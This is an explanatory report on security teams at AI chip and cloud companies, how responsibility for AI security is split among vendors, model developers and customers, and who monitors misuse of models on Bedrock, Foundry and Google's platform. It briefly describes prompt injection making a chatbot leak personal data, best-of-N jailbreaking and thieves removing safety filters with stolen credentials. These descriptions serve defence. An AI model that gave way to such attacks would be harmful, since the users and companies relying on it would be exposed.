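# Safety and security teams at AI chip and infrastructure companies, and their relations with model developers

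## The companies in the supply chain and the teams inside them

AI chip and infrastructure companies make and run the equipment that other companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. They design processors, build servers, write the low-level software that controls them and rent out computing time. Their customers include model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which train AI models and decide how to release them. Model developers usually run their models on machines that other companies built and often own. Those machines hold a developer's most valuable asset, the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

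Infrastructure vendors employ staff to protect that hardware and the people who depend on it. Some test chips by attacking them before the company sells them. Others test the company's own AI models, check that buyers are not fronts for smugglers, or respond to outside researchers who report flaws. These employees have different professional backgrounds and report to different managers. How far a model developer can rely on them depends on which team does a given job, what information that team can access, and who can overrule it.

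### From silicon to user

Chip designers form the lowest layer. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel design and sell accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Google designs the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon designs Trainium, mainly for their own clouds. Server makers mount the chips on boards and add firmware, which is software stored in a device that starts before the operating system and runs beneath it. Specialist firms write some of that firmware. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out the machines, as do neoclouds, cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Model developers run their models on this equipment, and deploying customers, such as banks and hospitals, build the models into their own products.

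Most of the large companies work in more than one layer of the supply chain. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains the Gemini models. NVIDIA sells whole server systems as well as chips. Model developers are also increasingly developing custom chips, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

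Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's software to summarise a patient's record. The software fetches the record, joins it to the question and sends both, encrypted, to the data centre that hosts the model. Guo and Tomlinson divide such a data centre into four zones. The request arrives in the access zone, where an AI gateway checks who is asking, limits how fast requests come in, counts the tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and routes the request to a suitable server. The gateway may also filter the content, and it often logs the question and answer.

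In the computing zone, the server passes the request to its accelerators. The weights have already moved from the storage zone into high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers package with the accelerator. To produce each token of the summary, the accelerator must read the weights again, along with a cache of what it has already processed. A large model does not fit on one chip, so it runs across several, joined by fast links within a rack and by a high-speed network between racks. The summary then goes back through the gateway to the hospital.

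The management zone controls every system that handles the question, though the question never passes through it. Operators use it to schedule work, watch for anomalies and reach each server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board. The BMC lets them restart the machine, change how it boots and install firmware, whatever the main operating system is doing.

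Summarizing a patient's record therefore depends on the hospital, the model developer, the cloud provider, the server maker and the chip designer. Encryption protects the record in transit and the model's weights in storage, but ordinarily protects neither while they are in use. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* explains that a machine has to decrypt data and models in memory before it can work on them. The record and the weights are then both readable on a machine to which the cloud provider has administrator access.

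### Security, safety and the loose use of "safety"

Security means protecting against an adversary who wants model weights, patient records or free computing time, and who tries another route when the first is blocked. Safety means preventing harm from a system that works as designed or fails without being attacked.

A hardware defect and an attack can look the same from the outside. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective processor that passed factory testing returns wrong results without an error message. A model running on that processor may give bad answers. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research on Rowhammer, an attack that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Researchers used it on a GPU, the most common kind of accelerator, and badly degraded a model's accuracy. In both cases, the hospital would see that the model had got worse.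 Better chip screening fixes the first problem but doesn't stop an attacker, so somebody has to work out the cause before the right team can start.

The vendors use the word "safety" in several senses, which can be confusing. In their car and robot businesses it means functional safety, the engineering discipline that keeps a machine from hurting people when a part fails. For those who build AI models it means keeping the model from producing harmful output. Sometimes it means security. In 2025 the product security team of NVIDIA's networking business advertised for a *Senior AI Safety Red Teamer* who would reduce "risk, threats, and vulnerabilities" in networking AI products. (A red team attacks its own side's systems to find weak points.) In 2026 NVIDIA ran the same job description under the title of AI security researcher.

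Security teams can also understate harm to outsiders when they classify it as a risk to the company. NVIDIA's AI red team, which works under the company's information security function, sorts risks into technical, reputational and compliance. It treats a model's bad behaviour as a reputational risk because it "reflects poorly on the organization". The team does test for what it calls harm and abuse, and it tries to get security engineers to think about it. Still, a category defined by embarrassment to the company is a poor fit for injury to other people, and an injury that nobody traces back to the vendor would score low.

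### What each team delivers

Titles vary more between companies than the work does, so it is easier to sort the teams by what they deliver.

| Team | What it delivers | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Product security, with the product security incident response team (PSIRT) | Security reviews before launch; fixes and public notices of flaws afterwards | Attackers who exploit the vendor's products |
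| Offensive research | Working attacks on chips, firmware and system software | The same attackers, ahead of time |
| Security architecture | Design features such as isolation, encryption and device identity | Whole classes of attack |
| AI red team | Attacks on AI models and the software around them | Attackers and abusive users |
| Model safety | Tests and limits on what the vendor's own models will do | Harmful output, with or without an attacker |
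| Functional safety | Evidence that a car or robot stays safe when a part fails | Faults |
| Cloud abuse | Warnings to tenants and suspended accounts | Customers who use rented machines to harm others |
| Trade compliance | Approved, questioned and refused sales | Illegal export and diversion |
| Corporate security | Protected staff, offices, networks, source code and signing keys | Intruders and insiders |

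Model developers are most likely to deal with a chip company's product security team, because it handles flaws in chips and firmware. AMD's *Security is a Priority* describes security reviews throughout hardware and software development, and a product security incident response team (PSIRT) that belongs to FIRST, the international forum of incident response teams. AMD can also assign CVE identifiers, the public numbers given to known security flaws. Anand Pashupathy, general manager of Intel's Product Assurance and Security group, speaks for the company in Intel's *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing*. Daniel Rohrer is NVIDIA's vice president of Software Product Security, Architecture and Research. According to Google Cloud's speaker page, *Daniel Rohrer*, his work has included confidential computing on GPUs, which runs work in a hardware-protected area that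 the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

Judging by its job adverts, NVIDIA's security work below that level is split among various teams, though adverts are better evidence of what a company wants done than of what its staff do. The networking business has its own product security team and advertised for a *Senior Product Security Processes and Operations Engineer* to lead its response to reported flaws. In 2025 NVIDIA advertised for an *Offensive Security Researcher* with at least twelve years in security to find flaws in firmware and system software, including on unreleased platforms. Its advert for an *Offensive Hardware Security Researcher* covers the chip designs themselves, and attacks that read secrets from side channels such as power use or that deliberately cause faults. The Server Platform Software team advertised for a *Senior Offensive Security Engineer*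 to attack NVIDIA's data-centre systems. The car business has a separate Automotive Offensive Security team, which advertised for a *Senior Offensive Security Engineer, Automotive* to break operating systems, boot code and firmware.

A security researcher who is placed inside a product team to attack its designs sees them early, while they are still easy to change. This matters because a flaw in a finished chip may be impossible to fix. But the researcher then works for the manager whose launch date the findings threaten. A central team is freer to report unwelcome findings, but it learns about the product later. NVIDIA seems to use both arrangements, and outsiders can check at least some of the results. In its public acknowledgements, NVIDIA credits at least eleven CVEs from 2025 to its own Offensive Security Research team and others to a member of its AI red team, alongside those found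 by university researchers and independent bug hunters. Publishing its own teams' finds suggests that NVIDIA wants more than to look good, since it could have fixed those flaws quietly.

Intel's offensive security researchers call their team INT31, after the last of the processor interrupts that Intel reserved for itself. The company also holds internal hackathons, in which staff attack products together. In what Intel calls a closed loop, product teams fix what the attackers found in current and future products, and then reviewers ask why regular testing had missed it. If testing is missing a whole type of flaw, the researchers recommend a tool or method that would catch it. This second step matters more than fixing the individual bug, since each generation of chips inherits much from the last. Intel also does separate defensive research to develop hardware and software mitigations, which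 it uses to support its product security incident response team (PSIRT).

Architects work even earlier in the process. AMD's *GPU Hardware Security Architect* must design features that protect customer data and the chip's control registers, and quantify the routes an attacker could take to reach them. AMD has also advertised a role in its product engineering organisation for secure device provisioning and silicon provenance, which means giving each chip an identity during manufacture so that others can later check that it is genuine and trace where it has been. In the advert, AMD describes this as a way to protect intellectual property and the supply chain, but the same identity would also help a trade compliance team look for a missing chip.

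AI red teams are newer. AMD was still setting one up in 2024, when it advertised for an *Information Security Manager, AI Red Team Lead* to develop the capability, starting with its people and processes. NVIDIA's team combines offensive security specialists with data scientists. Amazon's is part of a group called Threat Operations, which covers AWS, satellite communications, autonomous systems, advertising platforms and frontier AI models, according to the company's advertisement for a *Senior Security Engineer, AI Red Team, Threat Operations*. The person hired will attack training pipelines, running models and the infrastructure beneath them.

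According to its advert, Amazon also wants its red team to imitate sophisticated attackers to test whether its own defenders notice and respond. A cloud provider can rehearse the whole incident because it runs the machines. NVIDIA, as a chip designer, can do this only on its own network and services, and NVIDIA's *Red Team Operator* describes such exercises with the company's defenders. Most of its chips are in other companies' buildings, so its product teams may never learn that someone is attacking a GPU they have hardened.

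Cloud abuse teams and trade compliance teams similarly see different things. The abuse team acts on what tenants (customers who share the same infrastructure) do with the machines, while trade compliance at a chip designer mostly acts on who the buyer is. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang (2026) described NVIDIA's compliance team as a global team, backed by the legal and finance departments, that evaluates potential sales, investigates buyers and looks for red flags. US rules announced on 16 November 2026 extend the concern from the chip to the person using it remotely through an overseas data centre, whom the cloud provider can see but the chip designer cannot.

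Corporate security staff protect laptops, offices and accounts. Their work matters to AI security, even though it looks the least connected to AI, because a chip company's internal network holds its designs and may give a route to the keys it uses to sign firmware. An intruder who could sign firmware would have a way into customers' machines that no product feature was built to stop. NVIDIA's deputy chief information security officer, Julien Soriano, leads some of this work. Google Cloud's events site fairly lists him as a customer, in *Julien Soriano*, and Rohrer as a partner.

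### Who reports to whom

Most of these teams exist partly to delay launches and refuse sales, and the people they obstruct often outrank them, so it matters who the teams report to. NVIDIA changed several of its reporting lines in November 2026, while Congress was asking whether its chips had reached China through third parties.

Until then, NVIDIA had divided responsibility for compliance. Estrada (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* that the company had no chief compliance officer, according to its May 2026 proxy statement, a yearly document for shareholders. Senior executives managed the risks in their own areas, and the board's nominating and governance committee oversaw trade compliance.

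On 17 November NVIDIA's board created a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee of three directors. The company announced that its national security and trade compliance teams would report directly to this committee and, on daily operations, to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress. The committee was to meet at least quarterly, partly without management present, and to retain outside experts.

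Thirteen days later, Jensen Huang was back as chief executive and the plan had changed. NVIDIA announced on 30 November that a new chief compliance officer would report to the chief executive and the board. The chief security officer would report directly to the chief executive, as would a new vice president for global intelligence, who would lead a national security team with previous government experience. The chief security officer's role already existed and only its direct line to Huang is new, although AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, calls all three roles new. David Reber held the security post for four years and left in August 2026 for health reasons, and Saša Zdjelar replaced him, according to Technopolis News' *Chefe de segurança da Nvidia saiu meses antes da saída de Huang* (2026).

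It helps for a security officer to report directly to the chief executive. Nicholas Eftimiades, a retired intelligence officer who has trained corporate security staff, told Technopolis News that executives tend to keep security budgets to the minimum that regulation requires, because security brings in no revenue. A security officer who reports to the chief executive can contest such a budget in person, and can ask for a launch to be delayed without first persuading the head of the product.

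None of this makes the officer independent of the chief executive, which is awkward at NVIDIA. An independent panel is still investigating reports that foreign intelligence targeted Huang, who had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer suspected of diverting chips. Huang told the Senate committee on 3 December that he never gave her confidential information. A security chief with a concern about Huang would now have to raise it with Huang himself. NVIDIA announced an additional reporting line to the board for only one of the three officers, the compliance chief.

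Adrian Balfour, who chairs the advisory firm Envorso, told Reuters that having a second reporting line like this is perfectly normal, and that the real question is which line carries the power to hire, fire and set pay. John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, was more critical. He expects the role to be mostly ceremonial, and suspects it may even give Huang more discretion by creating the appearance of monitoring. Busenbark may be right, but he was predicting the conduct of someone NVIDIA had not yet hired. Balfour's test is more useful because anyone with the officer's contract and the committee's charter could apply it. It also works for an AI red team or a PSIRT. If the head of a product line sets the red team's bonuses, placing the team elsewhere on the organisation chart will not protect it for long.

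A security team's mandate limits it as much as its manager does. Don Aviv, who runs the security firm Interfor International, and the writer Jeremy Hurewitz have argued that companies define security too narrowly, as protecting buildings and guarding against cyberattacks and physical threats. Under that definition, no team is responsible for dealing with foreign intelligence services that cultivate an executive, or with suspicious business partners. Human resources, the legal department and the board normally handle personal relationships. NVIDIA's new intelligence team appears to be a response to this gap, but it reports to the chief executive, so it is badly placed to handle risks that involve him.

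Nearly all of the November changes concern where chips go and who buys them, so they matter less to a model developer than the headlines suggest. A developer wants to know whether the firmware on the chips that hold its weights is secure and how soon it will hear about a flaw. Huang promised the senators stronger physical and cybersecurity policies, teams and training, but gave them no way to measure whether he had delivered.

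### The commercial ties to model developers

The companies that employ these teams also have several kinds of business relations with one another, including supply, investment and joint engineering, and a single agreement contains most of them. In November 2025, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud, running on NVIDIA systems. NVIDIA would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. NVIDIA and Anthropic would also work together to fit Anthropic's models to NVIDIA's chips and NVIDIA's future chips to Anthropic's models.

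NVIDIA also competes with model developers. On 16 November 2026 it introduced Nemotron for Science, an addition to its own family of AI models. Huang told the Senate committee that open models, whose weights anyone may download, are important to American innovation and can help researchers improve AI safety and security. He may well believe this, but NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in open models. Every company that runs one on its own premises needs chips, while closed models bring in chip orders mostly through a few very large buyers with the power to bargain.

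Each of these ties affects the security teams differently. Co-design is probably the most useful to them, because engineers from both companies can ask for protections that would be impossible to add once the chip's design is final. The effect of investment is less clear. A vendor with $10 billion in a developer has good reason to want the developer's model weights kept safe, but also more reason to fear news that its own product exposed them. A company that rents machines to a developer has administrator access to them. If it also trains rival models, as Google does, the developer is trusting a competitor's employees with its most valuable file. A contract can forbid those employees to read the weights, but whether they are able to depends on how the system is engineered.

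### The three-way "Trust Dilemma"

Guo and Tomlinson set out the resulting problem under the name of a three-way "Trust Dilemma" among tenants, model owners and data centre operators. They take the phrase from NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI*, which spells out what each party fears:

- Model owners cannot trust that the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers) or the administrator will leave their weights alone.
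- Tenants, who own the data, cannot risk the operator reading it while the machine works on it. They cannot be sure that the model's owner will not misuse or leak it either.
- Operators cannot fully trust that tenants' work is free of malicious code, or that it will not try to seize control of the machine.

NIST's draft differs from NVIDIA's version in one detail, which is that model owners must protect the weights from sabotage, whereas NVIDIA's fear theft. Sabotage requires a different defence because encryption stops a thief from reading the weights but does not by itself prove that the model answering the doctor is the one its developer released.

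The *Confidential Inference Paper*, which Anthropic hosts, also describes three parties involved in running a model, beginning with the model's owner. One company often fills two of these roles. When Google serves Gemini from its own cloud, it is both owner and operator, so only the customer has to trust another party. A bank that runs a developer's closed model in its own data centre is both customer and operator, so the developer has the most to worry about. This concern has held back sales. NVIDIA observes that enterprises that must keep their work on their own premises often have to build a model or use an open one, because owners of closed models want cryptographic guarantees before they let the weights leave the owners' systems.

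NVIDIA's proposed solution to the dilemma is confidential computing, which it also sells. The processor keeps the work in a protected area, and the keys to the data and the weights arrive only after the machine has proved what software it is running. The white paper describes the aim as minimising who must be trusted. The operator no longer has to be trusted, but the company that designed the chip, wrote its firmware and vouches for its identity still does, and that company is not one of the three parties in the dilemma.

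## Dividing responsibility between vendor, model developer and customer

Cloud companies split security work with their customers under a standard arrangement called shared responsibility, in which the provider secures the cloud and the customer secures what it puts there. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS controls everything from the host operating system and hypervisor down to the physical security of the building. The customer manages the operating system on its rented machine, the applications and the firewall settings. Firmware sits below the host operating system, so AWS is responsible for it, even on a chip that AWS bought from another company.

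### How the line moves

The more of a system the customer rents ready-made, the less it has to secure. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* compares a company's own data centre, where the company is responsible for everything, with rented machines, managed platforms and finished software. The customer is always responsible for its data, its staff's devices, its accounts and who has access to what.

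A model developer can be either a cloud provider's customer or its supplier. When Anthropic rents machines to run its own models, it is a customer and has to secure the operating system and the software that serves the model. When it sells the same models through a managed service such as Amazon Bedrock, it is a supplier. A bank that uses Bedrock sends a prompt to a web address and gets an answer, and AWS runs everything in between. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps one deployment account for each developer in each region, copies the developer's software into it and gives the developer no access to it. The developer therefore can't see Bedrock's logs, the bank's prompts or the model's answers.

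The cloud rule divides responsibility between the provider and the customer, but AI services also involve the model developer. Under Microsoft's summary for these services, Microsoft is responsible for the infrastructure, the hosting of the model and the platform's safeguards, while the customer is responsible for its own data, the security of its prompts and compliance with the law. The summary assigns no responsibility to the company that trained the model.

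### The CoSAI framework

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project whose contributors include Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, has tried to include the other parties in the division of responsibility. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which the governing board approved on 26 May, sorts the work into five layers.

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable party |
|---|---|---|
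| AI business and usage | Regulation, policy and decisions about how to use AI | The organisation that uses the system |
| AI information | Data, and staff's unapproved use of AI tools | The organisation; the model provider |
| AI application | Products that contain a model | The application developer; the agentic provider |
| AI platform | Computing and the services that run models | The cloud or platform provider; the model provider |
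| AI model provider | Training data, model development and documentation | The model provider |

CoSAI also defines eight roles, and one company may fill several. Model providers train models, model-serving companies run them, and platform providers supply the computing. Agentic providers supply tools for building AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. The remaining roles are application developers, data providers, the people who govern an organisation's use of AI, and users.

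To assign a duty, a company breaks its AI system into components, works out who supplies each one, and names exactly one party accountable for the result. Other parties may do the work, support it or have no part in it. CoSAI, for example, makes the customer accountable for managing identities and access, and the cloud provider responsible for doing the work. For content filtering, the model provider is accountable and the customer is responsible.

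CoSAI gives the example of a prompt injection attack, in which an attacker plants text that the model wrongly treats as instructions. A company's chatbot then reveals personal details from a database. The model provider is accountable for how vulnerable the model was to the attack, and the platform provider for keeping the damage from spreading to other tenants. The application developer is accountable for letting the chatbot reach the database, and the organisation for deciding which data it could use. The method identifies what each of the four parties has to fix, but somebody still has to investigate which safeguard failed, and CoSAI can't settle that in advance.

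CoSAI doesn't always follow its own rule. For the most autonomous agents, it has the agentic provider share accountability with the application developer. Its summary of rented machines marks every layer as both fully the customer's and managed by the provider, although a later table splits the work sensibly. The matrices also have no column for the model-serving role. That omission matters because the company that runs a model is sometimes the cloud provider and sometimes the model's developer, as the next part shows.

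Chip designers, server makers and firmware writers have no role either, though an Intel employee was among the contributors. The closest role is the platform provider, which is accountable for "AI compute infrastructure". As evidence, CoSAI suggests that a customer ask a cloud provider for an independent audit report, a summary of its penetration tests and its commitments on incidents. None of these has to cover accelerator firmware. CoSAI also suggests asking for a list of software components, but from the model provider.

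The framework also doesn't define consequences for a party that fails in its duty, which CoSAI leaves to regulation, contracts and company policy. CoSAI puts content safety outside the framework's scope, even though the matrix has a row for content filtering. Customers therefore have to read the terms of the service they use to find out who is responsible for stopping a model from helping a criminal.

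### Who watches for misuse

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that prompts to its most capable models, and their answers, be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers the models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and each attempt looks minor on its own. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be spread even more thinly, so a system that checks each request and then discards it will miss them.

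The requirement clashed with what AWS had promised its customers. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated process in which classifiers, programs that label text by type of harm, checked for violations. No person read the prompts, and AWS might share only anonymised figures with a developer. AWS then announced Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock with a setting that customers had to turn on to let AWS share their prompts with the model's developer. InfoQ (2026) pointed out that Bedrock had passed many customers' legal and procurement reviews because of the old guarantee.

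AWS has since stopped the sharing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and answers from Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and its staff may review them, but Anthropic receives none of them. Anthropic requires customers to agree to this before they can use the models, unless AWS and Anthropic jointly grant an exemption.

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic runs its own models on Foundry, using either Azure's infrastructure or its own, and reviews whatever its safety systems flag. The Fable models are available only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Microsoft describes Anthropic as the data processor, the company that handles customers' data on their behalf. For OpenAI's models on the same platform, Microsoft does the hosting, monitoring and reviewing, and OpenAI doesn't get the prompts.

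Google's service, formerly Vertex AI and now part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, falls between the two. Google Cloud logs every prompt and answer for models it classes as "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and several of OpenAI's. Google and the developers both run automated tools on the logs, and Google employees may assess what the tools flag. In August 2026, Google Cloud had named only itself as running such tools.

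| Service and model | Who keeps the prompts | Who reviews flagged prompts | Does the developer see them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Claude Fable | AWS | AWS | No |
| Foundry, Claude Fable | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |
| Foundry, OpenAI's models | Microsoft | Microsoft | No |
| Google, Claude Fable | Google | Google, with automated tools from both companies | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the two companies' pages don't agree. Google tells customers they must enable sharing of Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic tells them the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both would be true if Anthropic's tools run on the logs inside Google's cloud, but a careful customer would want written confirmation of this.

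So different companies monitor the use of the same model, depending on where the customer bought it. AWS's reviewers know their own customers, but they didn't build the model and see only what happens on their own cloud. An attacker who divides a campaign between Bedrock and Foundry leaves part of the evidence with AWS and part with Anthropic, and neither company's published terms commit it to combining the evidence.

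Anthropic can connect more of the evidence when it runs the model itself, but some customers don't want the company to hold their data. InfoQ (2026) reported objections from Europe, where Foundry had no option to keep Claude's processing within the region. It quoted a practitioner on Reddit whose client, a large Dutch bank, had barred Anthropic's models on Foundry for this reason. One anonymous comment is weak evidence of how common such bans are, but Anthropic still lists only global and US options.

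Customers with bargaining power can avoid some of the monitoring. By default, Google's staff do not review prompts that customers with a negotiated master agreement send to Google's own frontier models. Google lists only one such model, a version of Gemini 4 Argon labelled "Cyber Permissive", which suggests it has fewer limits on hacking. Staff may still read flagged prompts that these customers send to Claude Fable.

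*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a plan that Anthropic developed with more than 100 customers to address the privacy objection. The customer keeps the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and send alerts to the customer's own security staff. No Anthropic employee needs to read anything. This seems a good design for catching a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen key. It is weaker if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the customer's own staff receive the alerts. Anthropic limits the programme to eligible organisations, so protection against this kind of misuse depends a good deal on how carefully it chooses them.

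Until the plan is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no retention. The current European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* extends this arrangement to 31 December 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* confirms that classifiers still check each request as it arrives. But for these customers, nobody keeps the prompts that would reveal the slower campaigns, which Anthropic required retention to detect.

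### Four events on one service

Suppose a bank builds an assistant for its customers on Claude Fable 5.2, which it gets through Bedrock on standard terms. AWS runs the model on accelerators from an outside chip designer. The table shows what happens in four cases under AWS's published terms. The companies' private contracts may include other terms.

| Event | Who can see it | Who can stop it | Who must tell whom | What nobody clearly owns |
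|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user seeks prohibited help, such as a way into someone's network | The bank, if it keeps logs; AWS, if its systems flag the traffic | The developer, through safeguards built in beforehand; the bank, by blocking the user; AWS, by suspending the bank | The bank must answer if AWS asks about its use | Telling the developer; linking attempts across clouds |
| A thief steals the bank's credentials | The bank, from its bills and activity logs; AWS, from unusual traffic | The bank, by cancelling the credentials; AWS, by suspending access | AWS may email the bank, which must answer | Warning the bank within a fixed time |
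| A flaw appears in accelerator firmware | The chip designer and whoever found the flaw; AWS, once it hears | The chip designer, by writing a fix; AWS, by installing it or withdrawing the machines | AWS's terms on data and abuse set no rule | Telling the bank and the model developer that the flaw affected them |
| The model gives harmful output | The user; the bank, if it keeps logs; AWS, if its systems flag the answer | The bank, by withdrawing the assistant; the developer, by correcting the model | AWS's terms on data and abuse set no rule | Getting the example to the developer |

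**Prohibited help.** The developer writes much of the policy on how its model may be used, but it can't see how customers use it. AWS tells public-sector customers to check that the developer's use policy permits what they plan, and to ask the developer for any exception. AWS then enforces the policy. Because the prompts all arrive through the bank's account, AWS can suspend the bank but can't single out one of the bank's users. Only the bank can do that, and only if it has linked its logs to the people who use its assistant.

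**Stolen credentials.** AWS's *Resource Hijacking* explains that a thief can resell access to the models while the account holder pays the bill. AWS sells a detection service, GuardDuty, which can pick up suspicious behaviour, such as a user logging in from a new location and removing the safety filters, the example in AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*. A patient thief would leave the filters alone, and the extra traffic might look like use of a popular new product. If AWS's abuse systems notice, AWS may email the address on the account. The bank would then first learn of the theft from an email questioning its own conduct, and AWS may suspend a customer that doesn't reply.

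On Foundry, the evidence of a theft is split between Microsoft, which handles the sign-in, and Anthropic, which handles the prompts. Microsoft may see a strange login, and Anthropic may see strange requests. Foundry attaches two request numbers to each answer, which let support staff trace a suspected problem across both companies' systems but don't require either company to look for problems.

When an accelerator has a firmware flaw, the chip designer's PSIRT hears about it and AWS installs the fix. The model developer and the bank have the most to lose, because the developer's weights were on the affected machines and the bank's prompts passed through them, yet they may not learn which machines were exposed or for how long. CoSAI would hold AWS accountable because the accelerator is compute infrastructure, but AWS usually relies on the chip designer to write the fix, and CoSAI gives the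 designer no role.

**Harmful output.** AWS's abuse systems check for violations of its terms or the developer's. If the assistant gives a customer confident but ruinous mortgage advice, that may not violate any policy, in which case the systems won't flag it. AWS holds the bank responsible for whatever the bank generates with Bedrock. The bank can correct its own product, but other customers of the same model will have the same problem until someone sends Anthropic the example. On Foundry, Anthropic might see the answer, but only if its own safety systems flagged it.

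### What the law adds

Legislators have placed most of the duties on the company that trains the model. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must test such a model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Under Article 55, the provider must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

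The Act's duty over physical infrastructure is awkward because a developer often runs its model in a building that belongs to someone else. The developer can then meet the duty only through its contract with the owner, so the Act in effect makes it responsible for negotiating good terms.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, are narrower. Their main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and SB 53 requires the framework to cover the security of unreleased model weights. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York. Bad mortgage advice wouldn't count as a critical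 incident, because the term covers only severe events, such as a model contributing to deaths.

Under both statutes, the deadline for reporting a serious incident starts only when the developer learns of it. If an incident takes place on Bedrock, AWS's reviewers may well see it before Anthropic, the developer of Claude, does. Neither statute requires AWS to report it, although AWS is best placed to notice. AWS would presumably tell Anthropic about anything grave, and a private contract may oblige it to.

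An infrastructure vendor comes under these laws mainly when it does something besides supplying infrastructure:

- It trains a large enough model of its own, as Google does with Gemini.
- It modifies someone else's model heavily. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company as the provider of the modified model if the changes took more than a third of the original training compute.
- It sells a high-risk AI system, such as one for medical or hiring decisions, under its own name.
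- It supplies tools, services or components for someone else's high-risk system. Article 25 of the AI Act has the two companies agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's provider needs to comply.

The last of these comes closest to connecting a chip company with its customers' customers, because it covers information and access as well as fault. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and only between the supplier and the system's provider. Product law applies more directly to hardware makers, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires them to report actively exploited flaws. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by making operators of large computing clusters check who their biggest customers were.

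### For and against a fixed split

CoSAI (2026) gives practical reasons for dividing responsibility in advance. After an incident, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the tenant and the application team blames the model, while the problem goes unfixed. A hospital that uses a diagnostic tool has to show its regulator who validated the tool and what happened when the underlying model changed. Naming the person responsible for validation is much easier before an audit begins.

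CoSAI also relies on the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. CoSAI concludes that nobody at the airline was clearly responsible for deciding what the chatbot could promise. That may be so, but the tribunal easily decided who was liable to the passenger. The airline lacked someone to check the chatbot's answers before they went out, and a matrix helps with that only if it leads a company to assign that job to a particular employee.

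Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) argues for applying the cloud responsibility categories to AI, with the customer taking on more responsibility as it builds more for itself. One advantage is that procurement staff already understand these categories. But because the categories are based on how much a customer has built, they don't show who reads the prompts, which differs between Bedrock and Foundry even when the customer has built the same thing on each.

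Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) accepts that the responsible party must be named, but argues that someone independent must also verify that the party did the work, as auditors do for cloud services. CoSAI has partly met this objection by listing evidence for each layer. However, most of the listed items are documents, and a customer could collect all of them without learning whether anyone would notice a stolen credential.

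The more serious objection is that a matrix can make a party accountable for failures it has no means to act on. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for content filtering. On Bedrock, Anthropic can build safeguards into the model before handing it over, but it would be accountable for failures it cannot see.

CoSAI's defenders could answer that an accountable party doesn't have to do the work itself, as long as it makes sure that someone does. Anthropic did this when it made human review by AWS a condition of access to its models. It had the bargaining power to do so because AWS wanted the Fable models badly enough to change a guarantee that its customers valued. But a bank has no such power over a chip designer it has never dealt with, and a small developer may have little over its cloud provider.

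A fixed split of responsibility is therefore worth having, but each party should also get the information and authority it needs to carry out its duties. The cloud provider should be accountable for a firmware flaw because it buys the chips and can demand early warning as a condition of purchase. It would then also have to promise the model developer and the bank that it will pass the warning on.

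## Making sure hardware runs genuine firmware and computes correctly

A cloud provider can warn its customers about a firmware flaw only if it knows what firmware its machines are running. An AI server has separate firmware for its BMC, main processors, accelerators, network cards and disks, and several companies write it. Security architects therefore try to make every device check its own firmware each time it starts. These checks don't catch calculation errors, which a genuine chip can make even when it runs genuine firmware.

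### How a server starts

Every check depends on a root of trust, the hardware component whose correctness everyone has to assume. Many vendors keep the details of theirs private, but Caliptra is an open design, so anyone can see how it works. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification, defines what the root of trust must do in the main chip of any device in a cloud platform. A chip of this kind starts roughly as follows:

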